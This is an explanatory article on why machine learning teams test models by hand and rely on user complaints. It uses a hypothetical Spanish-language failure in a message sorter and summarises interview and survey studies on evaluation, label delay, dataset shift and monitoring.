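# Why data scientists test AI models by hand and wait for users to report failures

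## What does it mean to know how a model behaves?

A machine learning model is a program that learns its rules from examples instead of having a person write them. A training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs fit the examples, and developers then have to test the model to find out what it has learned. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) contrasts this with ordinary design, in which designers build what they have in mind. Developers have to do this testing whether the model is a small classifier that filters spam or a large language model, which has learned from vast amounts of text to write its answers in prose.

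Much of the testing is informal. Before a release, someone types in inputs that might break the model, and afterwards the team waits for users to complain. How much a team can learn from these two habits depends on what there is to know about a model, and a single overall score measures only a small part of that.

### A good score with a bad slice inside it

A hypothetical company receives 1,000,000 customer messages a day and uses a model to sort them into urgent and not urgent. Support agents open the urgent messages within minutes, and the rest wait, sometimes for days.

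Before release, the team runs the model on a test set of 10,000 past messages that were not used in training. Each message has a label, the correct answer against which the team judges the model's output. An experienced agent assigned the labels by reading every message and marking it urgent or not. The messages have to be new to the model because deep learning models usually fit their training data almost perfectly, so their mistakes on it reveal much less about how they will do elsewhere, as *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) notes. Overall accuracy is the share of test messages for which the output matches the label, and the sorter scores 98.2%.

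Now suppose that 2% of the messages are in Spanish, and that the model gets 40% of those wrong and 1% of the rest. On a normal day:

| Messages | Number per day | Error rate | Wrong per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 20,000 | 40% | 8,000 |
| All others | 980,000 | 1% | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1.78% | 17,800 |

An error rate of 1.78% means the model is 98.2% accurate overall, even though Spanish messages make up only 2% of the traffic and produce 45% of the errors. If the team reduced the Spanish error rate to the 1% seen in other messages, overall accuracy would rise by less than a point, to 99.0%. If the model got every Spanish message wrong, it would still be 97.0% accurate overall.

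The Spanish messages are a slice, a subset of inputs that share a feature. When a model is wrong on a slice much more often than it is overall, the slice is a systematic failure. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* defines this condition formally as an average loss on the slice that exceeds the average loss on the whole population by more than a threshold ε. If a wrong answer counts as a loss of 1 and a right one as 0, the Spanish slice has an average loss of 0.40, compared with 0.0178 for all messages, so it qualifies under any threshold below about 0.38. A slice with an error rate of 3% is harder to classify, because the definition doesn't set ε and someone has to choose it.

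The shared feature matters as much as the error rate. If we grouped together the 17,800 messages the model got wrong today, the group would have a 100% error rate, but nobody could say which of tomorrow's messages belong in it. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) makes the same point about images, noting that a random set of misclassified pictures has a high error rate but is unlikely to be coherent.

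A test set can also reveal problems only in the slices it contains. A test set of 10,000 messages includes about 200 in Spanish, which is enough to reveal a 40% error rate if someone counts them separately. But a kind of message that makes up one in 10,000 will appear about once in the test set and 100 times a day in live traffic.

A model's behaviour is the pattern of its outputs across kinds of input, rather than one overall score. Cabrera and colleagues separate what a model does from why it does it, which is a question for research on explaining models. Their example of a description of behaviour is that a spam filter wrongly flags marketing emails 53% of the time. A person can act on that description without knowing how the filter works. The researchers tested such descriptions with 225 participants, who classified fake hotel reviews, satellite images or birds.

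Some participants worked alone, some had help from an AI that the researchers described as 90% accurate, and some also saw its accuracy on particular groups of inputs where it did much worse. These descriptions raised the joint accuracy of person and AI in some tasks, but they helped less where the AI's mistakes were already obvious or where people could not supply the right answer themselves. A support agent who knows about the Spanish slice can start by rereading the Spanish messages, which the 98.2% figure alone would give no reason to do.

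### Labels that come late or never

All of these figures depend on labels, and live messages arrive without them. Label delay is the time between a model's output and the arrival of the correct answer, which may never arrive. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) writes this delay as Δ, a number of time steps greater than or equal to zero. The delay is rarely zero in a working business, though that value is convenient for research.

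*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) distinguishes several patterns of label delay. The delay may be the same for every input, as with a periodic audit, or it may vary at random with the length of someone's queue. Some inputs never get a label, which amounts to an infinite delay. The model's decision can also determine which inputs get a label. In loan approval, for example, a lender sees repayment only from the applicants it accepted.

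The message sorter has this last problem. An agent opens a message marked urgent within minutes and can see whether it really was. A message marked not urgent may wait three days for a label, and it never gets one if an automatic reply closes the case. The company therefore learns about false alarms quickly, but it learns slowly, or never, that a report of a stolen card was put in the slow queue.

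Payment companies wait longer, commonly allowing 120 days or more before they judge a fraud model, according to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), which calls the wait a "blind period". Engineers in *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024) complained that the delay also varies unpredictably. Monitoring, the automatic tracking of a deployed model's inputs, outputs and results, gives engineers some information during the wait, such as how many messages the sorter marks urgent each hour. They still need labels to count how many of those decisions were right.

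### An engineer before release, a support agent after

The afternoon before the model's release, an engineer tests it by typing in an empty message, a message all in capitals, a sarcastic "thanks for the wonderful service", a stolen-card report full of typos, and one line in Spanish. These are edge cases, unusual inputs that she suspects the model will fail on. She has no sampling plan and keeps no fixed record of what she tried, which makes this ad hoc testing. *Zeno* (Cabrera, Fu and colleagues, 2023), a paper on a tool for evaluating models, connects such made-up inputs with dogfooding, the software industry's word for developers using their own product to find its faults.

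The Spanish line comes out right, which had a 60% chance of happening even at a 40% error rate, and she moves on. The sarcastic message comes out wrong, so she adds some sarcastic examples to the training data and retrains the model. Retraining can fix one failure and introduce another, so a careful engineer would save the message as a regression test, a stored input with an expected output that the team reruns on every new version of the model. She could also ask for a staged rollout, in which the team releases the new version to a growing share of users while watching for problems, but this team switches everyone over at once.

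Three weeks later a customer complains that she wrote on Friday about a stolen card and heard nothing until Monday. A support agent finds the original message, sees that it was in Spanish and that the model marked it not urgent, and forwards the complaint to the engineer as one the model missed.

### Why one complaint proves less than one bug report

A failure report is a user's description of how or why a model went wrong in one instance. It looks like the bug reports that software teams have handled for decades, so an engineer might naturally treat it the same way.

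For an ordinary bug, the ideal report leads the developer to the faulty code. In *What Makes a Good Bug Report?*, Zimmermann, Premraj and colleagues surveyed developers and users of the software projects Apache, Eclipse and Mozilla, and received 466 responses. Most developers valued test cases, steps to reproduce the problem, and stack traces, which list the functions a program was running when it crashed. Users found these the hardest to provide. But this information does exist for an ordinary bug, and one good report can be enough to find and fix it.

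A developer can't ask for a stack trace when a model gets something wrong. The sorter ran normally on the stolen-card message and produced the wrong answer, and no single line of code is at fault. Cabrera, Druck and colleagues (2021) point out in *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports* that the developer gets only the report and the input. For a classifier, the useful part of the report is usually the user's idea of why it failed, since the wrong category is plain to see. For an image-captioning system, a description of the error is often more useful, such as that the dog is holding a frisbee, not a tennis ball.

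Some failures that seem to form a pattern may also be due to chance. If the sorter handled Spanish as well as everything else, it would still get 1% of 20,000 Spanish messages wrong, or 200 a day. A team should therefore expect one complaint about a Spanish message, or even ten, from a model with no Spanish problem at all. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the same difficulty in reviewing 200 reports of flaws in a language model. A single prompt that drew a bad answer might point to a systematic problem, or might only reflect which prompts the tester had picked.

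Many similar complaints suggest a pattern worth checking, but complaints record only failures. Cabrera, Druck and colleagues give the example of a model that detects whether a person in a photograph is wearing glasses. Several users may report that it missed their clear frames, even though it handles most people with clear frames correctly. To count the successes too, the engineer can draw 100 Spanish messages at random and have an agent label them. She should find about 40 errors if the slice is as bad as the table shows, and about one if Spanish is no worse than the rest. The labelling takes an afternoon and distinguishes the two cases, which complaints alone can't do.

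It matters that she draws from all the Spanish messages, not just from those that resemble the complaint. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) passes on a warning about software that automatically searches for bad slices: a model that does poorly on the examples the software finds often does not do poorly on the whole slice they seem to represent.

The user's explanation may also be wrong. Perhaps the people with clear frames all wore them low on the nose, and the position caused the errors. Similarly, the Spanish messages that failed may all have been very short. Cabrera, Druck and colleagues built a check into their tool that lets the user change the suspected feature and run the model again. They suggest darkening the frames in the photograph. The engineer could translate the message into English and keep it the same length.

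### Three ways the data can change

Even a team that has measured every slice has measured it on past messages. Dataset shift is a difference between the data a model was built or tested on and the data it meets in use. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, consider three main kinds:

- **Covariate shift:** the inputs change while the correct answer for any given input stays the same, as when the company opens in Mexico and Spanish grows from 2% to 10% of messages.
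- **Prior probability shift, or label shift:** the mix of correct answers changes, as when a payment outage makes 20% of messages urgent instead of 5%.
- **Concept shift:** the correct answer for the same input changes, as when a wave of account thefts leads the company to treat "I can't log in" as urgent, though it was routine last month.

In the first example, the sorter's accuracy would fall from 98.2% to 95.1% because more of the messages would be in the language it handles less well. The model and its error rate on each language would stay the same. Real cases rarely involve only one kind of change. An outage that changes the mix of answers will also change the wording of the messages. Fernández-Narro and colleagues studied hospital records from 2008 to 2019 and models that predicted which patients would die in hospital. A major source of shift was the hospital's move from ICD-9, an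 international system of diagnosis codes, to its successor, ICD-10. They associated the move with worse predictions and found both covariate and concept shift in the data.

According to *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), concept shift is the hardest of the three for a model to withstand, because the change happens outside anything the model learned from. It can also be invisible in the inputs. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the extreme case, in which every cat becomes a dog overnight and every dog a cat, but the pictures look exactly as before. The log-in messages are a milder example. Customers write the same words, the sorter marks the same share of them urgent, and the old test set, with its old labels, still gives 98.2%. The team can see the change only in new labels, and for messages in the slow queue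 those come days later or not at all.

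## How do data scientists find out what their models do?

The team behind the message sorter learned about its model by testing it on made-up messages for an afternoon and from one complaint three weeks later. Both habits are clearly common, since researchers who ask practitioners how they work keep hearing about them. But most of these practitioners also use other methods, such as building small test sets, asking experts or watching dashboards. None of the studies counted the teams that only try inputs and wait for complaints, so we don't know how many there are.

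### What 18 practitioners told the makers of Zeno

Before designing the 2023 evaluation tool *Zeno*, Cabrera and colleagues interviewed 18 people for an hour each about their work on models for chatbots, finance, ridesharing, epidemiology and other uses. All 18 tried to raise their models' overall scores. They all also checked how the models handled real uses, because models that scored well in development often didn't perform as well in the product. One data scientist tested a text-analysis model separately for each client after finding that it did worse on kinds of text it hadn't been trained on, such as healthcare notes.

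Eleven of the 18 participants mentioned making up their own inputs to look for failures. The chief technology officer of a speech-training company, for example, had to choose a transcription service, so the team recorded some audio, sent it to several services and judged which output best suited its purpose. Two participants were trying automated ways to find errors, such as software that groups a model's mistakes, but they still relied mainly on people.

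Ten of the 18 built test sets for failures they suspected. A voice-assistant company kept sets of inputs with common typing mistakes, each paired with valid outputs, and ran them before every release. Such a set can show how common a failure is, as 100 labelled Spanish messages would for the message sorter. But an engineer who worked on a chatbot complained that the team's set had grown so large that having to fail fewer than five tests made progress very hard.

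The other eight did no behavioural testing, meaning checks of the model on particular kinds of input, although they all wanted to do more. An engineer at an AI consultancy blamed the lack of a system that was easy to set up. This count seems to conflict with the finding that all 18 evaluated their models on real uses. The eight probably looked at individual outputs but had no set of tests to measure how often a failure occurred. Since 11 people made up inputs and only ten built test sets, at least one person was trying inputs by hand without a test set.

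None of the people who tested model behaviour used a standard framework. They said existing tools didn't fit their data or their kind of model, so they wrote their own scripts and web interfaces. Teams ran these inconsistently and in different places, and often lost track of how earlier versions had performed. Records of past performance are useful when a supplier changes a model without asking its customers. For example, one speech-training company needed its transcripts to include filler words such as "um", but Google's service stopped detecting them after an update, so the company moved to Amazon.

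Twelve of the 18 worked in teams where customer service staff read users' complaints and passed them to the engineers. Most of the complaints were one-off instances or broad descriptions, and the engineers struggled to reproduce them. To deal with this, the voice-assistant company set up an internal website where anybody could enter an input and the output they expected. The team then used the entries as regression tests for new models.

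These are counts of people who mentioned a practice in a fairly open conversation. Someone who tries inputs by hand every week might not think to mention it, so 11 of 18 could be too low. The interviews also don't show whether the 12 teams with a channel for complaints found most of their failures some other way first.

### From one odd output to an idea of the model

Each input a person tries produces one output, which the person then has to interpret. In *What Did My AI Learn?*, Cabrera, Ribeiro and colleagues treat this as sensemaking, the process of building an explanation from scattered observations and revising it as new ones come in. The result is a mental model, a person's working idea of how the system behaves. The engineer with the message sorter needs one to guess which messages the sorter will get wrong next.

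In her example, the sorter marks the sarcastic message "thanks for the wonderful service" as not urgent, though the customer is furious about a missing payment. From this one message, she supposes that sarcasm is the cause. She could check by writing ten sarcastic complaints and the same ten in plain words. If the sorter gets only the sarcastic ones wrong, she can add to her idea of the model that it treats polite words as sincere. If it gets the plain ones wrong too, the problem is with complaints about payments, and adding more sarcasm to the training data won't help much.

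To test their account, the researchers built AIFinnity, a tool for analysing models that work with images and text. They asked ten data scientists to use it to choose an image-captioning model while thinking aloud. The tool's sequence of steps matched how the participants thought, and they used it to find and confirm a variety of model behaviours. This gives the account some support, though the participants were using software designed around it, on a task the researchers had set. The study shows that data scientists can work this way when a tool guides them, but it is much weaker evidence of how they usually work before a release.

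One study suggests that people often skip the checking when left to themselves. In *Faulty or Ready?*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023) gave 18 practitioners an imaginary model that sorts photographs of rooms by type, such as kitchen or bedroom, to help blind people understand the spaces they live in. In the scenario, an intern had trained the model on pictures from a web search and then left. The participants saw its test accuracy, some example pictures and a confusion matrix, which is a table showing which categories the model mistakes for which. They had to say whether the company could deploy the model and, if not, what to fix.

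Most of the 18 participants worked by trial and error. They looked at the pictures the model got wrong, guessed at a cause, and proposed to change the data or the model and see whether the score went up. Only three tested a guess another way, for instance by covering everything in a picture except the suspected feature and checking whether the model's output changed. A better score after retraining is weak evidence that the guess was right. One participant thought the model had missed a bedroom because the bed was unusual, and that the training data needed more unusual beds. Adding them might well raise the score even if the bed had nothing to do with the mistake, because the model would have more bedrooms to learn from.

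The researchers also planted a case of dataset shift. The training pictures were polished, high-resolution images from the web, whereas users would take everyday photographs with simple cameras. Only two participants worried about whether the model would work on the users' photographs. Several said they didn't care about such shifts because they would try to get representative training data anyway. Three quarters of the more experienced participants needed a prompt from the interviewer before they discussed searching for failures that weren't already visible.

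Balayn and colleagues also found that hardly anyone used the debugging tools that researchers had published, mostly because they had never heard of them. The exceptions were a common program for viewing training curves and a few methods for explaining a model's outputs, chiefly saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most influenced the output. All 18 participants had at least three years' experience in industry or public organisations, although four had built an image model only a few times. They had about an hour to describe what they would do with a model they couldn't run, with no colleagues or users to ask, so the study is better evidence of what data scientists think of first than of everything they do before a real release.

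### Language models and the "vibe check"

By 2025 many teams were building products on language models trained by other companies. Between February and May that year, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people who worked on such products in fields including healthcare, law and education (*Results-Actionability Gap*, 2026). Twelve began with a "vibe check", trying some prompts and judging the answers by feel. One interviewee called these checks "irreplaceable". Seventeen collected feedback from users, 15 worked with experts such as lawyers, and 13 ran automated tests.

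Those counts add up to 57, an average of three of the four kinds of evaluation per person. Vibe checks usually came first. A data scientist who worked on tools for law enforcement wrote some prompts by hand to learn what to look for in the answers. He then generated a larger batch of answers with different prompts, models and settings, put them in a spreadsheet and asked users to rate them.

Some people had made their vibe checks fairly orderly. The designer of a creative writing assistant ran the same kind of prompt for a range of characters and scored each result out of ten to see which prompt did best. This left a record, but the scores were still her judgment of whether a line sounded like something the character would say, and another person could disagree with all of them. Only three of the 19 people could explain at all clearly what they did during a vibe check.

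User feedback was even more common, though many who collected it had doubts about it. It usually came from a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. A researcher working on legal documents pointed out that an answer to a legal question can go wrong in very specific ways, and a thumbs-down doesn't show which. Some teams added a menu of likely complaints. Others watched people use the product, which sometimes changed what the team counted as a failure. A researcher on a voice system for cars recalled tests in which users were delighted by behavior that the technical staff saw as a bug.

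Nahar, Kästner and colleagues (2024) report in *Beyond the Comfort Zone* that software developers at Microsoft had the same trouble deciding what counts as a bug. They interviewed 26 people in the company's product teams, then ran a survey in which 182 people answered the questions about language models. Ten interviewees mentioned bugs that had reached users or edge cases that testing had missed. Survey respondents rated a list of known problems, and laborious manual testing rated highest, at 76.6%, compared with 46.5% for choosing metrics ad hoc and 36.3% for lacking proper ways to evaluate.

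These figures appear to be the shares of respondents who reported each problem. Van der Maden and colleagues cite the first as the share of effort that teams spend on manual testing, but the survey that Nahar and colleagues describe asked about agreement and difficulty. Developers can find manual testing a burden without spending three quarters of their time on it.

*From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) reports that 82% of its survey respondents had "vibe-tested" a language model, meaning they had judged one by trying their own prompts or tasks. That figure deserves little weight here. The respondents were 51 volunteers recruited on social media, nearly all of them daily users of AI tools, and most people who use these tools every day will have done that. The figure also doesn't show how a company tests a product before selling it.

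### Who is watching after release?

Monitoring should reduce the need to wait for complaints. In *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025) asked 91 practitioners in 11 countries whether they monitor the machine learning systems they have in use. In total, 77% said yes: 47% used automated monitoring, 19% monitored manually, 9% relied on user feedback and 2% combined these methods. These add up to 77%, so they seem to be shares of everyone who answered, with each person counted once.

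On that reading, about eight people in the survey relied on users to tell them about problems, and another 21 or so didn't monitor at all. The second group presumably also hears about failures from users, if at all. Together the two groups make up 32% of the sample, a substantial minority but far too few to show that most teams simply wait for complaints.

A team can also monitor a model and learn very little about its behaviour. Practitioners in the survey tracked response times, memory use and crashes as well as accuracy, often with the same software. The message sorter could get 40% of the Spanish messages wrong while its dashboard shows fast responses and no crashes. Practitioners working with generative AI, which produces text or images, often monitored it by hand because they couldn't find suitable automated tools.

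The answers about past problems show why a lack of known failures is poor evidence that a model works. Of all respondents, 58% monitored their systems and had met problems in use, while 19% monitored and had met none. About three quarters of those who monitored therefore knew of problems, compared with just under half of those who didn't. The unmonitored systems may have been simpler and broken less often, or they may have broken just as often without anyone noticing.

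Survey respondents also reported how long it takes to identify and fix a problem. The most common answer was one or two days, from 44% of respondents, while 39% said three days or more. These times cover only problems that somebody eventually found. The stolen-card message took three days to reach an agent, but by then the Spanish slice had been failing for three weeks, and nobody had been timing that failure.

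Naveed and colleagues mention an earlier survey of 188 practitioners in which most models in use had no monitoring. That finding and their 77% can both be true, because a person who monitors only one of their five models can still truthfully answer that they monitor.

### People checking the work of agents

The newest systems in these studies are agents, which combine a language model with tools to carry out a task in several steps. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied 20 teams in depth and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. Their main results come from the 86 responses about agents in use or in a pilot phase. Among those who answered the question about evaluation, 74% relied on people to check outputs, 52% used another language model as a judge, and 42% used fixed rules. Respondents could choose more than one method.

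The 74% includes several kinds of human checking, so it doesn't prove that teams still test agents informally, though it is sometimes taken that way. In one of the 20 teams, an agent suggests how to deal with a fault in a running system, and an engineer checks every suggestion before deciding whether to carry it out. This is much more thorough than typing in a few inputs before release. Other teams had domain experts review the answers during development. The figure also includes checking by users, so it combines planned review with something closer to waiting for complaints.

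Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark, which Pan and colleagues define as a curated set of tasks with expected outputs. These teams relied instead on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which compare results from users given different versions of a product. Collecting and labeling the cases for a benchmark takes months in some fields. Feedback from use can also be slow. A team whose agent handled insurance approvals learned of some mistakes only through financial losses or delays for patients.

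### How far the numbers carry

The studies give very different impressions of how much teams depend on users, partly because they asked different questions.

| Study | Who answered | Checking by people | Learning from users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cabrera and colleagues (*Zeno*) | 18 interviewees | 11 made up inputs | 12 got complaints through customer service |
| van der Maden and colleagues | 19 interviewees | 12 did vibe checks | 17 collected feedback |
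| Naveed and colleagues | 91 survey respondents | 19% monitored manually | 9% relied on feedback for monitoring |
| Pan and colleagues | 31 of those surveyed | 74% used human checks | No separate figure |

The interviewers counted anyone who mentioned user feedback, whatever else that person did. In the monitoring survey, each person seems to have been counted under one main method. A team with good dashboards and a complaints inbox would therefore be among the 17 of 19 in the interviews but not among the 9% in the survey. So most teams in these samples hear from users, but far fewer name users as their main source of information.

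The samples are also small. If the 18 people in the *Zeno* interviews had been chosen at random from all practitioners, 11 of 18 would be compatible with a true share from about 39% to 80%. For the 74% of 31 people who used human checks on agents, the range would be about 57% to 86%. But neither sample was random, so the real uncertainty is larger and can't be calculated.

Cabrera and colleagues found their first participants through social media and contacts at technology companies, and those people suggested others. They stopped recruiting when the last few interviews revealed nothing new. This is a sensible way to learn what kinds of practice exist, but a poor way to estimate how common each one is. The same applies to the 18 engineers studied in *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, and combining several such groups doesn't produce a representative sample.

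The surveys have a similar problem on a larger scale. Microsoft's researchers emailed 12,878 people and got 332 responses, under 3%, all from one company with more resources than most. In the monitoring survey, 35% of respondents lived in Pakistan, 23% in Australia and 20% in the United States, and two thirds worked in teams of ten people or fewer. Pan and colleagues set out to study successful deployments and reached many participants through their own professional networks, so a team that abandoned its agent after a bad failure was unlikely to be included. Pan and colleagues ask readers not to treat their figures as fixed estimates of how common a practice is.

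The people in these studies were also describing their own work, and no researcher checked their answers against what the teams had run. They may well have made their testing sound more careful than it was. "Data scientist" is a loose description of who answered. Six of the 18 people in the *Zeno* interviews had that job title, as did 13% of the respondents to the monitoring survey. The rest were mostly engineers, managers, researchers and designers, and they had much the same habits.

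The best-supported claim is that people still do much of the checking themselves. This appears in both the interviews and the larger surveys, among people building classifiers in 2023 and agents in 2025. The larger surveys also support the claim that a sizeable minority of practitioners have no monitoring. The evidence that teams mostly learn about failures from complaints is much weaker, because no study traced a set of failures back to whoever noticed them first.

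### Where the habits have become procedures

Some data scientists work more formally than the 2023 interviews might suggest. Nearly half of the respondents to the monitoring survey had automated at least part of their monitoring, and juniors were about as likely to have done so as people with long experience. Of the 19 people working on language-model products, 11 were trying to make their informal checks reusable, though most of those 11 said they hadn't yet succeeded. Only six of the 19 described keeping records of their methods for others to use.

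Four of the five teams that had built a benchmark for their agents made it from material they already had, such as test cases, logs and support tickets. Several teams started with a small set of questions and agreed answers, recorded what users did with the product, and added new cases to the set after an expert had reviewed them. This routine still relies on testing by hand and on users' reports, but a failure that someone finds once stays in the tests.

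The raw counts, ten of 18 people with test sets in 2023 and five of 20 teams with benchmarks in 2025, don't establish a trend such as a decline in formal testing. The first study counted even a list of typing mistakes as a test set, while the second required a curated set meant for systematic evaluation. The systems also differed, and the right answer is much easier to write down for an urgent message than for an agent's five-step plan.

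Two of the agent teams also used random sampling. A language model scored its confidence in each answer, and experts reviewed the low-scoring answers and a random share of the high-scoring ones. The random share is important because a model can give high scores to wrong answers across a whole slice. If a support agent at the message company had read 200 messages a day, drawn at random from all the traffic, about 28 of a week's messages would have been in Spanish, and the sorter would have got about 11 of those wrong. The agent would probably have noticed the pattern two weeks before the customer with the stolen card complained.

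## Why do they test by hand and wait for complaints?

A support agent could read 200 random messages a day in a little over three hours, at a minute each. That seems a small effort compared with the harm of leaving a stolen-card report unopened for three days, yet few teams do it. Practitioners give several reasons, some of them good, but none of the researchers who asked them removed an obstacle to see whether a team then tested differently.

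### Nobody has written down what "urgent" means

To write a test, an engineer needs an input and the right output for it. The message company has plenty of inputs but no written rule for the outputs. A stolen card is urgent and a question about opening hours isn't, but two experienced support agents might disagree about a customer who is moving house tomorrow and wants to change her delivery address. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the same problem with AI agents. Two engineers can read the same specification and interpret differently how the system should handle edge cases.

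Teams leave much of what they know about their models undocumented. For *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech*, Hopkins and Booth (2021) interviewed 17 people at startups, established firms outside the technology industry and one city government. The chief technology officer of a language-learning startup had learned from past user feedback which errors mattered. Interviewees rarely wrote such lessons down, and only the city government analyst described a deliberate effort to do so. Someone with this knowledge can test a new model quite well by hand, but a new colleague can't, and the team loses the knowledge when the person who has it leaves.

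There are also too many possible inputs to test. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10 to the power of 80 possible 20-word messages. Most are nonsense, but the rest are still too many to list. Ordinary programs also accept endless inputs, but a programmer can read their code. If the code treats every refund above $100 alike, a few tests around $100 are enough. The sorter has no such rule in its code to read, so a test on one stolen-card message is weak evidence of how it will handle the next.

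These difficulties explain why a test set is always incomplete, but not why a team would have none. Every agent at the company would agree that a message about a stolen card is urgent in Spanish too, so the team could at least test cases like that.

### A complaint is a free label

In 2021 and 2022, Shreya Shankar, Rolando Garcia and two colleagues at Berkeley interviewed 18 engineers responsible for models in use, at companies ranging from fewer than 100 employees to more than 1,000. They report in *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* that much of the data preparation and retraining ran on a schedule, but people still had to judge the results, decide on releases and track down faults. This was the opposite of what the researchers had expected, which was that companies had automated most of the work of releasing and maintaining models.

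One reason was that labels arrived late. An engineer at a small finance company said that feedback came at least two weeks late, and sometimes never came, so a fault discovered today might be two weeks old. To shorten the wait, one small language-processing company spent two to three years building a system in which people labelled live data, and a marketing company hired freelancers to label about 20 items by hand each day. At the message company, labelling 20 random messages a day would turn up a misjudged Spanish message about once a week.

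Paying for labels creates another problem because the people who assign them disagree, as three of the engineers had found. A manager at a bank said a team needs "a very clear human definition" of its labels, however many it collects. The team would therefore still have to write down its unwritten rule about what is urgent.

Complaints provide labels without any of this expense. The customer with the stolen card told the company that a message in the slow queue was urgent before anyone there had worked it out. For a team with no labelling budget, complaints like hers are the first labels for messages the model marked not urgent.

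Whether late labels justify waiting for complaints depends on why the labels are late. A lender can't know this month whether a new borrower will repay next year, however much it spends. An agent can label a customer message in a minute, so the message company lacks labels only because nobody has assigned the work.

### Bugs that nobody thought to test for

The engineers took some precautions. Ten of the 18 described staged rollouts. A large cloud-computing company released each new model first to test machines, then to two increasingly large groups, and finally to all users, so that the team could catch problems before they reached most customers. After each stage, engineers reviewed the results and decided themselves whether to continue. At a financial technology company, staff could also pose as customers of a chatbot in a test area away from real users, and insult it to see whether it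 swore back.

The paper's title comes from a remark by the engineer who described the cloud company's stages. The engineer's team couldn't predict how a model would behave in use, so it released the model to a few people first to find out. Staged rollouts like this are partly a controlled way of waiting for failures.

Ten engineers also added failures from live use to their validation sets, the labelled examples they used to judge new versions. At the language-processing company, every wrong prediction went into a queue that three people reviewed once a week. Analysts then collected more data of the same kind for the validation set. The manager at the bank instead grouped a model's errors before release and built a set for each group on which the model did badly.

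Even so, most of the bugs they described were one of a kind. One engineer had forgotten to remove special characters, such as apostrophes, from the text going into a language model. Another found that a program had corrupted the value it used to fill gaps in the data. In a third case, half of the values in one input had been missing for a "long time". A few mistakes did recur across companies, such as swapping the labels of two categories or training a model on information it wouldn't have in use. But a test prepared in advance covers only failures that someone has thought of, which didn't include the corrupted filler value.

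A manager working on self-driving cars recalled that somebody had swapped two variables while changing the training code. Training accuracy was high, so no test failed. A colleague happened to notice the mistake while reading the code, and the manager thought the team would never have found it any other way.

The claim that bugs are one of a kind needs some care, because *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* counts a bug as one-off when other interviewees didn't mention it. The 18 interviewees worked on products as different as advertising and bioinformatics, so a bug that only one of them mentioned could still recur every few months at that person's company. The finding is good evidence that no standard list of tests would suit everybody, but weaker evidence that a team can't learn from its own past bugs.

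Different bugs also tended to produce the same symptom, much lower accuracy in use than in tests before release. A team can check for this drop without guessing the cause, if it gets labels soon enough to measure accuracy in use.

Ten of the engineers had a central queue of bugs that everyone added to, and it often held more than they could process in time. They tagged the entries to decide what to look at first. An engineer at a cybersecurity company examined the queue closely only after seeing the same kind of mistake for a large number of customers. A team in this position has little reason to look for more failures, because it already has more than it can fix.

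Quick repairs keep the cycle going. The language-processing company's model kept failing to recognise the name of Egypt's president, which people spell in many ways. Retraining would have meant going through the training data and relabelling it, so the engineer added a rule that accepted similar spellings. This was sensible, but it didn't show whether the model also failed on other names with many spellings. Such rules also accumulate, and an engineer at a large company thought it too risky to remove them even after the model had improved. That company's weekly review and years of work on labelling hadn't ended the patching.

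### Alarms that can usually wait

Automatic monitoring should warn a team before a customer does. According to the engineer at the cloud company, the hard part is choosing the alert threshold, which "no one knows how to set".

If the message company's team checks 50 measures of the sorter's inputs and outputs every hour, and sets each alert so that ordinary variation triggers it in 1% of checks, it would get about 12 false alarms a day. Loosening the limits to bring that rate down to 0.1% would cut false alarms to about one a day, but a real problem would have to be larger to trigger an alert.

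One engineer at a large company said that people ignore most alerts and guessed on the spot that 90% of them "aren't immediate". The engineer still wanted to know that something was happening but didn't need to act at once, so the figure isn't a rate of false alerts. The engineer could remember only one alert in years that had got anybody out of bed. Others described the same experience without giving a number. New engineers at an advertising company panicked during their first two turns on call because they couldn't tell which alerts mattered, so the company had them shadow a colleague first. The company was also working on a second model to predict which alerts an engineer would act on.

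Some teams silence the alerts, and then they can miss a real fall in performance. This gets worse when the engineer who chose the limits leaves, because colleagues inherit dozens of numbers with no explanation of why they were chosen.

*A Human-Centric Perspective on Model Monitoring* (Shergadwala, Lakkaraju and Kenthapadi, 2022) reports much the same from 13 practitioners. One had worked on an app that people used more at weekends, and asked how monitoring software could tell a regular weekly change from an abnormal one. Another said that getting a midnight call about a change in the data that turned out not to exist would make them "mad". The researchers had recruited people who either built monitoring tools or needed them, and who were therefore likely to mention what the tools lacked, but any business whose product use varies over the week faces the weekend problem.

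Even a perfectly tuned alert could miss the message company's problem. Alerts of this kind go off when something changes, but the sorter had been getting 40% of Spanish messages wrong since its first day, so those errors were already part of the software's baseline. Complaints are noisy too, but each one comes from an unhappy customer who expects an answer, so it is probably harder to ignore than one of the day's many alerts.

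### What a small firm can afford

No two of the companies that Hopkins and Booth studied evaluated their models in the same way, but ten of the 17 participants relied heavily on test cases they had picked by hand. One called this first step "weak but useful". Seven also put early versions in front of real users. Several weighed how much testing to do in house and how much to leave to users. Feedback from users costs much less and shows whether an error matters to anyone, but every mistake users find reduces their trust in the product.

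A tight budget can limit how often a team retrains its model and whether it keeps old versions for comparison. At a startup whose model analysed videos of dogs, performance dropped unpredictably every time the team added data and retrained. A richer, listed company in the study trained the same model several times and kept the best version. The startup couldn't afford that, so it put off adding new data until its users' needs forced it to. It could keep its old models and datasets for comparison only because Google had given it free credit for storage. A language-learning startup had decided that it was "too early" to pay for keeping old versions, which makes it hard to tell later whether a new model is worse.

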